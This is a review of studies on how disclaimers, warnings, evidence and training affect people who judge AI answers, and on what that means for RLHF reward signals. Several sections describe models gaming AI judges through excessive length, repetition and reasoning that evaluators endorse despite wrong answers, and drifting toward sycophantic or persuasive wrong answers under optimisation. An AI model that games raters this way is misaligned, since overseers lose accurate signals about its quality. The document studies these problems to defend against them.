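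The same knowledge can also help someone write better falsehoods. Guo and colleagues had GPT-4o produce 2,000 false claims with different amounts of guidance from the playbook, and had the simulated adults rate them. Guidance on which techniques to combine raised average believability from 2.68 to 2.94. When the model simulating the adults received the full briefing, its ratings of those claims fell below the original 2.68. The test included no true claims, so it shows only that the briefed model gave lower ratings. Guo and colleagues did not repeat the test with people.

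### When recognizing a technique helps

A technique is evidence that an answer is wrong only if the technique appears more often in wrong answers than in right ones. The larger the ratio between the two rates, the stronger the evidence, by the formula used earlier for AI-authorship labels.

Suppose a rater judges 100 right and 100 wrong answers. Invented quotations appear in 30 of the wrong answers and 2 of the right ones, so an answer with an invented quotation has about a 94% chance of being wrong. A confident tone appears in 70 of the wrong answers and 65 of the right ones, so a confident answer has about a 52% chance of being wrong, barely above the 50% for all the answers. A rater who rejected every confident answer would reject 65 right answers along with 70 wrong ones.

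Guo and colleagues' playbook gives only half of the information this formula needs. It shows how often techniques appear in claims that fact-checkers chose to review, only 4.3% of which they rated as true, but not how often the techniques appear in accurate writing. Appeals to authority appear in 65% of the reviewed claims, but accurate writing also cites authorities often, so such an appeal is not strong evidence of falsehood. A correct answer about drug safety, for example, should probably mention the regulator.

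The difference between right and wrong answers may be even smaller in a rater's work, because the same model often writes both in the same style. Techniques that are errors, such as an invented quotation or a misreported statistic, should remain informative, and a rater can check them against a source. Emotional language, confidence and appeals to experts are less useful unless a developer has counted how often they appear in answers already known to be right or wrong.

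Even when a technique is more common in wrong answers than in right ones, raters can go wrong by taking its absence as a sign of quality. If it appears in 60 of 100 wrong answers and 20 of 100 right ones, a rater who rejects every answer that uses it is left with 120 answers, 40 of them wrong. Raters have to judge those 120 by their content, and the gain that Guo and colleagues found on unfamiliar claims gives no reason to think that a lesson on techniques would help them do so.

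## Disclaimers and warnings for people who check AI answers

A rater who has looked for suspicious techniques still has to decide whether the answer is correct. Researchers who study AI advice give participants a similar decision, showing them a question and an AI's answer and asking whether they would use it. The researchers already know whether the answer is right. The goal is appropriate reliance, which means following the AI when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong.

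These experiments are closer to rating than studies of attitudes are, because accepting a wrong answer to a logic question is an error that researchers can count. But unlike raters, who can reject an answer without knowing the right one, participants usually have to give an answer themselves, so someone who doubts the AI but has nothing better may submit its answer anyway.

### A disclaimer, highlighted words and implied answers

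*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025) compared three ways of making people more careful with AI advice. The researchers recruited 400 Americans through Prolific and analyzed the results of 397. Each person answered two difficult logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two photographed jars. People first answered each question alone, then saw advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o and answered again. They earned a small bonus for correct answers at both stages.

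The team assigned the advice at random, so that about half of it was wrong on the LSAT questions. One group saw plain advice, and each of the others saw one of these versions:

- Disclaimer: a closing sentence reminded people to verify the information, because the AI might not know their full situation.
- Highlighting: red or pink marked the words to which the model had given a low probability when it wrote them.
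- Implied answer: people saw the argument or the steps of a calculation, but had to work out the recommended answer themselves.

Bo and colleagues counted only cases in which the AI disagreed with a person's first answer, because only then did the person have to choose between the two. They calculated how often people followed correct advice (H in the signal detection formulas) and how often they followed wrong advice (F). They divided the first rate by the second to get what they call the appropriate reliance ratio. A ratio of 1 means people followed correct and wrong advice equally often. The table shows the LSAT results.

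| Advice | Correct advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% | 1.17 |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 1.62 |
| Highlighting | 52% | 38% | 1.35 |
| Implied answer | 58% | 37% | 1.54 |

All three versions reduced overreliance, meaning people followed less of the wrong advice, though the disclaimer's effect was borderline (p = 0.05). People also followed less of the correct advice with highlighting and with implied answers, but neither drop was statistically significant. Only the disclaimer significantly improved the ratio (p = 0.04).

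The ratio can rise when people only become more distrustful, so it is not a pure measure of discernment. In the earlier example of 100 right and 100 wrong answers, the unwarned rater has a ratio of 1.6 and the distrustful rater 2.0, although their d' is nearly the same. The disclaimer's result is more convincing than its ratio alone, because people followed wrong advice less often and correct advice no less often. A rough calculation from the pooled rates gives a d' of 0.26 for plain advice, 0.70 with the disclaimer, 0.36 with highlighting and 0.53 with implied answers.

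Caution is still warranted because the experiment used only two LSAT questions and the groups did not differ significantly in how many final answers they got right. The disclaimer's improvement was also the only significant one among twelve comparisons of the ratio across both tasks, and chance alone could easily produce one such result.

The estimation task gave no such improvement. Here advice counted as helpful if it was closer to the true number than the person's first estimate. Because people can follow a number partway, Bo and colleagues measured the weight they gave it:

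weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Someone who first guesses 600, sees advice of 800 and settles on 700 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. Each cell in the next table gives the share of helpful advice that people followed, then the share of unhelpful advice they followed. The table uses three definitions of following.

| Advice | Moved toward it at all | Moved more than halfway | Adopted it almost completely |
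|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 91% / 85% | 80% / 61% | 47% / 32% |
| Disclaimer | 91% / 78% | 74% / 53% | 39% / 21% |
| Highlighting | 93% / 77% | 80% / 58% | 30% / 23% |
| Implied answer | 67% / 57% | 45% / 45% | 34% / 33% |

The disclaimer significantly reduced complete adoption of unhelpful advice, from 32% to 21%, but people also adopted less of the helpful advice. The implied answer made people ignore much of both kinds. By the halfway definition, they followed helpful and unhelpful advice equally often, perhaps because finishing the calculation seemed like too much work.

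Bo and colleagues suggest that the results may have differed because the advice in the estimation task was longer and more detailed. Another possible reason is that a reminder to verify an answer can only help people who are able to verify it. People can check an LSAT argument by rereading the question, whereas they can't count beans hidden behind other beans in a photograph. The experiment did not test this second explanation.

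Across all the groups, people's confidence in their LSAT answers rose more when they had wrongly followed or wrongly ignored the AI's advice than when they had chosen correctly. The disclaimer helped here too, because people who saw it and followed the AI gained less confidence from wrong advice than from correct advice. Highlighting made people consider the advice less accurate and less helpful, but didn't reliably make them better at using it.

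Taking more time didn't lead to better decisions either. People took longest with the implied answers, while the disclaimer added hardly any time. But each person saw the disclaimer only four times, and Bo and colleagues caution that its effect may not last with long-term use.

### Where general warnings helped and where they failed

Other experiments give less support to general warnings. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, compare 18 experiments relevant to chatbots that organizations offer to customers, patients or employees. They conclude that general warnings about errors are among the easiest measures to add but have the weakest and most mixed effects.

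In an experiment by Kıyak and colleagues, the familiar notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. Spearing and colleagues found that measures focused on sources made people more skeptical of AI in general but did not significantly reduce the influence of particular AI-written falsehoods. However, Bo and colleagues cite a classroom study in which a disclaimer reduced students' reliance on incorrect AI guidance.

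Blanchard and colleagues suggest analyzing such failures by separating skepticism, verification and reliance. A person can suspect an answer without checking it, check it without finding the error, or use it despite the suspicion. Most of the experiments measured only whether people relied on the answer, so they don't show at which of these steps a warning failed. Spearing's result is an exception, because skepticism rose but the falsehoods kept their influence. A rater's job already calls for some skepticism, so a reminder that AI makes mistakes may add little unless it leads raters to check answers better.

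More specific information seems to work better. According to the review, citing sources and making inconsistencies noticeable reduced reliance on wrong answers, while explanations alone could increase reliance on both right and wrong ones. Unlike a source, which makes an answer easier to check, an explanation may only make it feel complete. When Cabrera and colleagues told people where an AI tended to fail, those people detected more errors and relied on the AI more appropriately in three areas. The evidence for this approach is still limited, and developers can use the approach only after finding out where a model fails.

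### When people stop saying "I don't know"

Raters can also protect themselves from a persuasive wrong answer by admitting that they can't judge it. In Wen and colleagues' study, "not sure" counted as a rejection, so an evaluator who switched from "not sure" to a confident yes could turn a rejection into a false approval.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments, with 3,132 participants in total, on how this willingness changes when an AI's answer is available. Each participant got six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of the turtle in an Italian animated film, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose details that rarely appear in online text, and the AI model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, was almost always wrong about them.

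In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, compared with 6% for people who could ask the AI. The tool sometimes failed to respond, so the team repeated the experiment with saved AI answers. This time, people without AI declined 44% of the questions and people with the saved answers declined 3%.

The other three experiments tested whether money would make people more careful. Half of the participants earned 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and got nothing for declining to answer. The researchers explained this rule once in one experiment and repeated it at every question in the other two. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared without people having to ask for it.

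| Experiment | Paid for accuracy | Declined: without AI → with AI | Correct: without AI → with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule explained once | No | 17% → 1% | 28% → 10% |
| Rule explained once | Yes | 21% → 2% | 33% → 17% |
| Rule repeated | No | 32% → 2% | 28% → 11% |
| Rule repeated | Yes | 41% → 8% | 27% → 16% |
| Automatic advice, rule repeated | No | 35% → 1% | 27% → 7% |
| Automatic advice, rule repeated | Yes | 39% → 7% | 27% → 14% |

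With the AI, people answered more questions but got fewer right, so its answers must have led some people to abandon correct answers, as well as replacing some "I don't know" responses. Yet in the experiment that measured confidence, it rose with the AI from 29.6 to 75.9 out of 100 without payment, and from 37.7 to 73.5 with payment.

Payment made people with the AI more accurate, and they asked for its advice less often. When the researchers repeated the rule at every question, the average number of requests fell from 5.27 to 4.53 out of six. People with the AI also declined to answer somewhat more often, but still far less often than people without it. In that experiment, the group with AI got 16% of questions right, declined 8% and got 76% wrong. Declining every question would have cost them nothing, but by this calculation they lost about 6 cents per question, while the paid group without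 AI roughly broke even.

Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer lowers the point at which people think they know enough to respond. They also argue that people weren't sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because the AI was nearly always wrong. But the participants didn't know that. Someone who expects an AI to be right most of the time has a good reason to use its answer, even if each mistake costs 10 cents. The participants may have overestimated the AI's knowledge of films rather than become less cautious. The researchers say that nobody has tested whether people would say "I don't know" as rarely with an AI that is usually correct. If they did, that might be reasonable.

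Under either explanation, offering raters a "not sure" option gives little protection if they seldom choose it once they see a confident answer. Paying for accuracy helps somewhat, but Wen and colleagues' evaluators received bonuses for correct verdicts and still approved many wrong answers. None of the five experiments tested a warning, so a warning might bring back some of the missing "I don't know" responses.

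### Following more advice without choosing it better

Accuracy can also improve if people accept everything a usually correct AI recommends, but that would do nothing to protect a rater. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, found such an improvement when they gave people more information about an AI's verdicts.

In the experiment, 240 people with experience buying or evaluating used cars judged whether 16 asking prices were reasonable. An AI based on GPT-5.1 assessed each car from its photographs and technical specifications. Three automotive experts had determined the correct answers, and the researchers chose the listings so that the AI was right on 75% of them.

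Some people saw only the AI's overall verdict. Others also saw a written explanation, the AI's separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the specifications, or both. The rates in the table come from the published results.

| Information shown | Correct verdicts followed | Wrong verdicts followed | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict only | 68% | 56% | 61.8% |
| Separate verdicts added | 72% | 64% | 63.1% |
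| Explanation added | 72% | 60% | 63.9% |
| Both added | 77% | 65% | 66.9% |

People with the most information made about five more correct decisions in every hundred, but they also followed more wrong verdicts. These rates give a d' of about 0.31 with the overall verdict alone and 0.38 with everything added, a very small difference. If half of the AI's verdicts had been wrong, people behaving the same way would have made about 56% of their decisions correctly in both groups. Anyone who had accepted every verdict in the actual experiment would have been right 75% of the time, more often than any of the groups.

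Showing people the separate verdicts reduced the share of AI errors they caught from 37.5% to 25.0% when the verdicts agreed with each other, but made practically no difference when the verdicts disagreed. People treated agreement as evidence that the overall verdict was right, even though the researchers had kept the AI equally accurate in both cases.

Both verdicts came from the same model, which could make the same mistake twice. A developer who shows raters several automatic checks of an answer could falsely reassure them in the same way, especially if one model produces all the checks.

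Mishra and colleagues did not compare people who saw the AI's advice with people who judged the cars without it, so their results bear on how to present the advice, not on whether to show it.

### Thinking first and having the evidence at hand

Cognitive forcing is meant to make people think before they accept an AI's advice, typically by making them commit to an answer before they see the AI's. In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues tested it on decisions about nutrition in which some of the AI's suggestions were wrong. Mishra and colleagues summarize the result as less overreliance but more effort.

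The LSAT experiment suggests that thinking first isn't enough to stop people from following wrong advice. All participants gave their own answer before seeing the advice, which Bo and colleagues regard as a form of cognitive forcing. People with plain advice still followed 56% of the wrong advice that contradicted their answer. They might have followed more without answering first, but the experiment had no group that saw the advice immediately. Raters who have to solve every problem before reading the AI's solution will also judge far fewer answers.

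Another approach is to put the evidence where people can easily inspect it. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) had 208 people evaluate an AI's verdicts on eight claims from professional fact-checking websites. Each verdict came with two documents that people could open in the same window. They had up to five minutes to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research.

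People accepted 73% of the correct verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones, which corresponds to a d' of about 1.0. They distinguished correct from wrong answers better than people did in the used-car experiment, but the tasks were too different to isolate the effect of the evidence. Every group had access to the documents, so the experiment doesn't show how people would have done without them.

The experiment does show that people will read evidence when it is easy to reach. About 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people opened neither. In earlier work, people given links to outside sources clicked on one only 22% to 28% of the time. But people in an experiment with little else on the screen may be more willing to read than a rater with a long queue.

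Warren and colleagues also compared a bare statement of the verdict and the AI's certainty with two kinds of written explanation, one giving reasons for the verdict and the other giving reasons for the AI's uncertainty. Neither explanation changed how well people distinguished correct verdicts from wrong ones. In the two explanation groups, 55% and 57% of people opened all the evidence, compared with 83% of those without an explanation. People given explanations made no worse decisions, but a rater who skips the source because an explanation sounds sufficient could miss an invented quotation.

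### Training people to judge AI answers

Training could help raters know what to check, but few trials measure whether it makes them better at judging AI answers. Mozannar and colleagues (2023) taught people to recognize kinds of questions that an AI tended to get wrong. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, report that this training made people more accurate when they classified images with an AI's help, but not when they answered exam questions with a language model.

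One reason, according to Stringham and colleagues, was that the automatic method for finding the model's weaknesses had described them imprecisely. Another was that the earlier study had measured the accuracy of people's final answers. A person might learn that the AI is bad at a kind of mathematics problem but be unable to solve the problem without it, so their final answers would not improve even though the training had worked. This matters for raters, who need to recognize a wrong answer but don't always need to supply a right one.

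The team therefore tested whether people could predict when the AI would fail. Before and after training, twenty people, mostly doctoral students in language technology and their friends, said whether they would use the AI for each of the same 20 questions. Eighteen predicted its failures better afterward, and the average gain was large (0.88 standard deviations). People without graduate training in computer science improved by 20 percentage points, compared with 11 for the others.

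The study had no untrained comparison group, so some of the gain may come from seeing the questions twice. The training also misled people about some subjects. Accuracy at predicting failures on questions about moral scenarios fell from 64% to 12%, apparently because people applied the descriptions where they didn't fit. Participants also predicted failures from the question alone, whereas a rater has to judge a particular answer.

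Even with an accurate description of a weakness, raters still have to do most of the work of judging individual answers. Stringham and colleagues considered a group of questions worth teaching about if the AI gave at least one wrong answer for every two right ones, so up to two-thirds of the answers in such a group could be right. A description is therefore more useful for deciding where to spend extra time than as a reason to reject an answer.

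Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) tested broader training in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*. They held a two-hour workshop for French students aged about 13 to 15 that explained how language models work and why fluent answers can be wrong. The students also practiced evaluating answers and improving the questions they gave the AI. Two days later, 76 of these students and 40 who had not attended solved six science problems with an AI's help.

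For half of the problems, the researchers suggested a question for the AI that left out important information and usually led to a poor answer. Trained students were better at judging whether the AI's answer was correct, in that their verdicts depended more on whether the question had been complete. After using an incomplete question, they asked a follow-up 59% of the time, compared with 28% for the other students. Their final work averaged 11.4 out of 20, against 10.3 for the others.

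The comparison is weaker than a randomized trial because the researchers assigned whole classes according to their timetables, and 27 students who had attended the workshop missed the test. The correctness judgments also covered only cases where students had accepted the suggested question. Trained students rejected more of the incomplete questions, so the two groups judged somewhat different sets of answers.

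Results from other short courses are less encouraging. Clerc and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Puppart and Aru, which reported that a short AI literacy lesson did not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) trained 60 people to write better prompts for an AI that helped them rank items for survival. After the training, the AI copied people's wrong rankings less often and gave better advice. But people's mistakes still carried over into its answers and made their final decisions worse. A rater who asks a second AI to check an answer could run into the same problem by telling it which verdict they favor.

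## Whether these defenses would protect the scores used to train AI

A defense can work in a single experiment and still leave a developer's training scores no better. The case for using forewarning, inoculation or labels on raters needs four premises:

1. An answer's persuasiveness moves raters' scores even when its correctness stays the same.
2. The defense weakens the pull of persuasiveness more than the pull of correctness.
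3. The effect lasts through the hundreds of judgments that a rater makes.
4. The effect survives when a developer trains a model on the defended raters' scores.

The evidence gets thinner down the list.

### How persuasiveness moves scores

Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers reported fewer factual errors in assertive answers, even though those answers contained more. Overall scores also depended only loosely on accuracy, since refusing to answer lowered them far more than a factual error did. The researchers included some answers that the models had written for a different question. Crowdworkers rightly marked these as irrelevant but also reported more factual errors in them, although answering the wrong question doesn't make a statement false. The researchers suspect that people first formed an opinion of the whole answer and let it influence their other judgments. If so, a good impression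 may also lead people to miss real errors.

Agreeing with the user can also win approval. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) cites earlier research in which people tended to prefer answers that matched a user's beliefs, even after the researchers accounted for truthfulness.

However, no single surface feature seems to explain much about which answers people prefer. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports that length, sentiment and politeness each had only a limited influence on people's choices. This doesn't contradict the first premise, because a short, neutral answer can still be persuasive. But it suggests that teaching raters to ignore one such feature would change few of their choices.

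### Why general distrust cancels out

Many developers ask raters to choose the better of two answers. A simple model shows what a defense has to change in that case. Suppose a rater's impression of an answer is:

score = q + βs − c

Here q is the answer's quality, s is its persuasiveness apart from quality, β is how strongly persuasiveness pulls on the rater, and c is the rater's general distrust. The formula that developers use to fit reward models turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

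P(rater prefers A) = σ( [q(A) + βs(A) − c] − [q(B) + βs(B) − c] )

= σ( [q(A) − q(B)] + β[s(A) − s(B)] )

If suspicion makes a rater subtract the same amount, c, from both answers' scores, the rater still prefers the same answer, however large c is. The choice can change only if the rater subtracts more from one answer than from the other.

Suppose answer A is correct but plain (q = 1, s = 0) and answer B is wrong but persuasive (q = 0, s = 1.5). The table shows how four raters would choose.

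| Rater | Score for A | Score for B | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense (β = 1, c = 0) | 1 | 1.5 | 38% |
| More distrustful (β = 1, c = 1) | 0 | 0.5 | 38% |
| Discounts quality and persuasiveness by half | 0.5 | 0.75 | 44% |
| Less swayed by persuasiveness (β = 0.5, c = 0) | 1 | 0.75 | 56% |

The undefended rater and the distrustful rater both pick the wrong answer, B, about 62% of the time. The rater who discounts everything by half chooses closer to random but still favors B. Only the rater who has a smaller β and still responds fully to quality chooses A more often than B. A rater who distrusts only answers that sound too persuasive would also do better, because that suspicion grows with s and so works like a smaller β.

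An AI-authorship label can do little to protect these scores. Raters already know that an AI wrote both answers, so the label, if it has any effect, will probably raise c for both.

Scoring answers one at a time doesn't rescue general distrust either. A suspicious rater would give lower scores, but Shapira and colleagues use a standard formula for the ideal result of RLHF that shows why training would ignore the change:

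trained probability of an answer ∝ starting probability × e^(λ × reward)

The symbol λ stands for how hard the developer optimizes. Subtracting the same c from every reward multiplies every answer's weight by e^(−λc), and this factor cancels when the weights are rescaled to add up to 1.

Raters' distrust matters if developers raise it unevenly, for example by warning only the raters who score one of the two models. It also matters if a developer trains only on answers that raters approve outright, because stricter raters would let fewer wrong answers into the training data but also reject more right ones.

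Few experiments measured how much persuasiveness and correctness each influenced people's judgments, as the second premise requires. Warnings about persuasive intent roughly halved persuasion, but they may also have made people less responsive to good evidence. Guo and colleagues' briefing and Bo and colleagues' disclaimer came closer to reducing the influence of persuasiveness without reducing that of correctness, but neither improvement is well established.

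### Whether a warning lasts through a day of rating

People stop noticing things they see repeatedly, which psychologists call habituation. Most research on warnings comes from computer security. *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings*, a review, describes a study in which the time people spent on a message fell from about 15 seconds to 2 seconds within three exposures. It also describes brain scans in which activity in visual areas dropped markedly the second time people saw a warning. *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects* notes that this "warning fatigue" can make people behave less securely.

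According to *The Impact of Multidimensional Warning Messages on Payment Security Behavior*, people often respond less to repeated warnings in familiar payment tasks that they want to finish quickly. Rating has some of the same features, so raters may also respond less to a warning they see repeatedly. But spending less time on a warning doesn't prove that it has stopped working, since a rater who already knows what it says might only glance at it and still check the answer.

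Changing a warning's appearance can help, as research described in *The Role of User Behaviour in Improving Cyber Security Management* also found, but the change has to be noticeable. *When information security depends on font size* explains that people may ignore even a new warning if it resembles notifications they already know.

The nearest evidence from people who rate AI outputs comes from a Google DeepMind study, *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), in which people judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. Some raters had help from an AI fact-checker, and the interface warned them in several places that the checker's material could mislead them. When the checker's verdict was wrong, raters who saw it together with its reasoning still did worse than unassisted raters. The warnings were therefore not enough to prevent overreliance,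 but every assisted group received them, so the experiment doesn't show how raters would have done without the warnings.

These raters judged about 14 sentences per hour. If an interface showed the same warning with every sentence, they would see it for the third time within 15 minutes.

A warning that works only some of the time might not change which answer wins overall. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, point out that a reward model learns from the average of judgments people make in different states, such as rested and exhausted. They propose that if stressful work shifts many raters' judgments in the same direction, collecting more judgments will not remove the shift. They have not tested whether this happens, but the same averaging applies to a warning that wears off. If a warning halved β in a fifth of the judgments between answers A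 and B and did nothing in the rest, B would still win about 59% of the time. The warning would have to work in about two thirds of the judgments before A won more often than B.

Raters can also improve with experience. When Jain and colleagues ran a later round with the same pool of raters, unassisted people judged 82.7% of the sentences correctly, up from 75.1%. The researchers attribute the gain to practice, although they did not randomly assign raters to get more practice. In that later round, showing raters the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence lowered their accuracy on the sentences where the AI's confidence was lowest. A developer therefore can't assume that a defense that helps new raters will help experienced ones.

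### What developers ask raters to check

Requiring raters to find evidence may keep working for longer than a warning, because they have to provide the evidence each time. In *The Many Dimensions of Truthfulness* (2021), crowdworkers had to give a source's web address whenever they judged a statement's overall truthfulness. They spent an average of 85 seconds on this judgment and less than 10 seconds on each of the other qualities they rated. Their times fell as they worked through the statements. The researchers call this a learning effect, but people may also have searched less carefully.

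Some influential projects asked for much less checking. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes how Anthropic, an AI developer, collected comparisons for an early assistant. Anthropic told crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful" and to reward only answers that were both helpful and honest. The researchers presume that this instruction explains why their models became somewhat more honest. But they did not expect crowdworkers to do much fact-checking, and the crowdworkers often preferred answers with links that didn't work. Even a clear instruction about honesty did not lead them to click on the links, which takes a few seconds.

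For *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), researchers collected 1,330 comparisons of answers to questions that contained misconceptions, and told crowdworkers not to use outside sources. That rule might suit a study of people's unaided preferences, but a developer that gave it to raters would prevent them from checking answers against outside sources, which a good warning should prompt them to do.

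Cost is an obvious reason to ask less of raters. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) reports a cost of about $7.50 per claim to verify claims in AI answers from scratch, with three people labeling each claim and two more settling difficult cases. At that price, verifying an answer with ten claims would cost about $75, and verifying both answers in a comparison about $150. A single rater with the source on screen would cost much less, but developers would still have to choose between checking a few answers thoroughly and collecting many quick opinions.

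Little is known about the effects of smaller changes to raters' working conditions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls interface design "more of an art than a science" because researchers have not closely studied how subtle changes affect the way people use a model.

### How training responds to a weaker pull

The reward model is trained on raters' choices and never receives the warning they read, so a defense can affect training only by changing those choices.

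Whether judges' changed choices help depends partly on whether they make the reward favor correction over agreement. Shapira and colleagues show that optimization produces more agreement if agreeing answers tend to earn higher rewards than correcting ones, and less if they tend to earn lower rewards. When optimization is light, the average rewards determine the direction. Under heavy optimization, a few answers with extremely high rewards can change the outcome.

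The researchers tested the idea on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of questions, the agreeing answers had the higher average reward. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. When they chose from more answers, the one they kept agreed with the user's mistake more often on questions where agreeing answers had scored higher on average, and less often on the others.

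To illustrate what this means for a defense, suppose a model starts out equally likely to give answer A or B, and the reward model has learned the raters' scores exactly. The table uses the formula for trained probabilities to give the results at three values of β. These results are not a forecast.

| Pull of persuasiveness (β) | B's lead in reward | Share of B after moderate training (λ = 4) | Share of B after heavy training (λ = 10) |
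|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.5 | 88% | 99% |
| 0.8 | +0.2 | 69% | 88% |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | 27% | 8% |

Reducing β from 1 to 0.8 slows the move toward the wrong answer, but heavier training cancels the benefit. Reducing β below about 0.67 reverses the move, toward the right answer, and heavier training then helps. A defense that halves the pull could therefore make a large difference on one pair of answers but only delay the problem on another.

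### When the model cannot get any better

A second illustration shows why hard questions are a particular problem. Imagine that a model has a fixed capacity to divide between quality and persuasiveness, so that q² + s² = 1, and that training finds the mix with the highest reward, q + βs. The solution is:

q = 1 / √(1 + β²)

s = β / √(1 + β²)

Lowering β from 1 to 0.5 raises quality from 0.71 to 0.89 and reduces persuasiveness from 0.71 to 0.45. The raters' defense works as hoped, because the model now gets more reward from improving its answers than from making them more persuasive.

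Suppose the model can't raise quality above 0.5, perhaps because it has too little knowledge of the subject. It can still increase its reward by becoming more persuasive. Persuasiveness rises to 0.87 for any positive β up to about 1.7, so halving β from 1 to 0.5 doesn't change the final result. Larger values of β raise persuasiveness further. The disputed QuALITY experiment may have been an extreme case of this, since its critics found that the model usually hadn't received enough of the story to work out the answer.

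This illustration assumes that training continues until the reward can't rise any further. In real training, the penalty for moving away from the starting model makes a smaller β more useful. If all the available answers to a question are equally good, the trained probabilities depend only on λ × β × s, so halving β has the same effect as halving λ. On those questions, a defense that halved β would slow the model's drift toward persuasive wrong answers, but the developer could achieve the same by optimizing half as hard. Optimizing less would also slow improvement on questions where the model can still get better, which the defense wouldn't do.

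### New tactics

Raters learn to resist the tactics they have been shown, but training rewards any tactic that still works. The same problem arises when developers block an automatic judge's weaknesses one at a time. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), researchers trained a model against a small AI judge and found that it won higher scores with excessive length, repeated dialogue and unnecessary questions. After they filtered out some of the simpler tricks and added a reward based on length, the model learned others. All of these tricks worked less well on a much stronger judge, Claude 4.5 Opus. This suggests that improving a judge's general ability may work better than teaching it a list of tricks, but the researchers did not train against the stronger judge, so doing that might have exposed new weaknesses.

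Adding more judges may not solve the problem if they share a weakness. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) tested this on school-level mathematics problems by combining the verdicts of several AI evaluators. Accuracy improved at first, but with longer training it fell while the reward kept rising. The model had found patterns of reasoning that most of the evaluators endorsed even though the solutions were wrong. Human raters who have all taken the same lesson may also share gaps.

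A developer can respond by collecting new judgments as the model changes. Anthropic did this for its early assistant. For roughly five weeks, it updated the models that crowdworkers talked to, about once a week. With regular updates, raters would see new tactics before the model had fully exploited them, and the developer could revise the lesson. But someone has to recognize a new tactic first, which requires checking some of the answers raters approved against reliable evidence.

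### The best case for the defenses

These defenses are cheap, and verifying a single claim can cost several dollars, so even a small improvement in judgment might be worth having. A short lesson on checkable errors, such as invented quotations, is the most promising defense because raters learn what to look up.

Warnings and lessons make most sense when raters also have source material, enough time and tools for checking. In the simple model, better evidence increases the weight raters give to quality, while a successful defense reduces β, the weight they give to persuasiveness. Suppose that evidence multiplies the weight on quality by one and a half and a defense halves β. The chance of choosing answer A over answer B rises from 38% to 50% with evidence alone, to 56% with the defense alone, and to 68% with both. The combination has not been tested, and a warning might add nothing once raters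 have the evidence.

Jain and colleagues found some support for the evidence part of this combination. On 280 difficult sentences, raters who saw search results and selected quotations, but not the AI's verdict or reasoning, were more accurate than unassisted raters. Where the AI's verdict was right, their accuracy was 79.3%, compared with 71.3% without help. Where it was wrong, their accuracy was 64.0%, compared with 61.5%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. In the later round, when the raters had more experience, the evidence no longer gave a significant benefit.

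Tools can also help automatic raters. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that searching the web and running code made AI annotators' choices more accurate in many cases, but not all.

Developers could also save their raters' time for difficult cases. The 280 difficult sentences in Jain and colleagues' study, about 15% of the full set, were those on which the AI fact-checker was least confident. Using the majority verdict of evidence-assisted people on these sentences and the AI's verdicts on the rest gave an accuracy of 91.3%, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. A developer could reserve its warnings for such cases too. Raters would see them less often, which should slow habituation, and each warning would mark an answer that needed extra care.

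Another option is to change the answers that raters compare. *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (2024) suggests showing raters pairs that are equally assertive. If s is the same for both answers, persuasiveness cancels out just as distrust does, and answer A would win 73% of the time without any warning. But a reward model trained only on such pairs would learn nothing about how to score assertiveness and might still reward it by accident. A developer would need some other way to discourage it.

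### The missing experiment

The closest existing experiment used a simple driving game instead of text. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, taught people how a vehicle gained and lost points on a grid, then had them compare pairs of short routes. They randomly assigned people to receive ordinary instructions, training to compare the points earned along each route, or training to compare how close each route came to the best possible driving. Each group had 10 people, and each person compared 50 pairs. The researchers then learned a reward function from each group's choices and tested how well a vehicle that followed it would drive under the true rules.

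Both kinds of training changed people's choices as intended. Training people to compare routes with the best possible driving produced rewards that led to near-optimal driving more often than the control group's choices did. Training them to compare points led to comparatively poor driving, even though they followed the method. When the researchers trained people on this game and then had them judge a different one, only the simpler method, comparing points, carried over. They suspect that using the other method while learning a new game left people too tired. Getting people to judge as intended therefore doesn't guarantee a better-trained system, so a study of warnings or inoculation would have to measure both people's judgments and the system trained on them.

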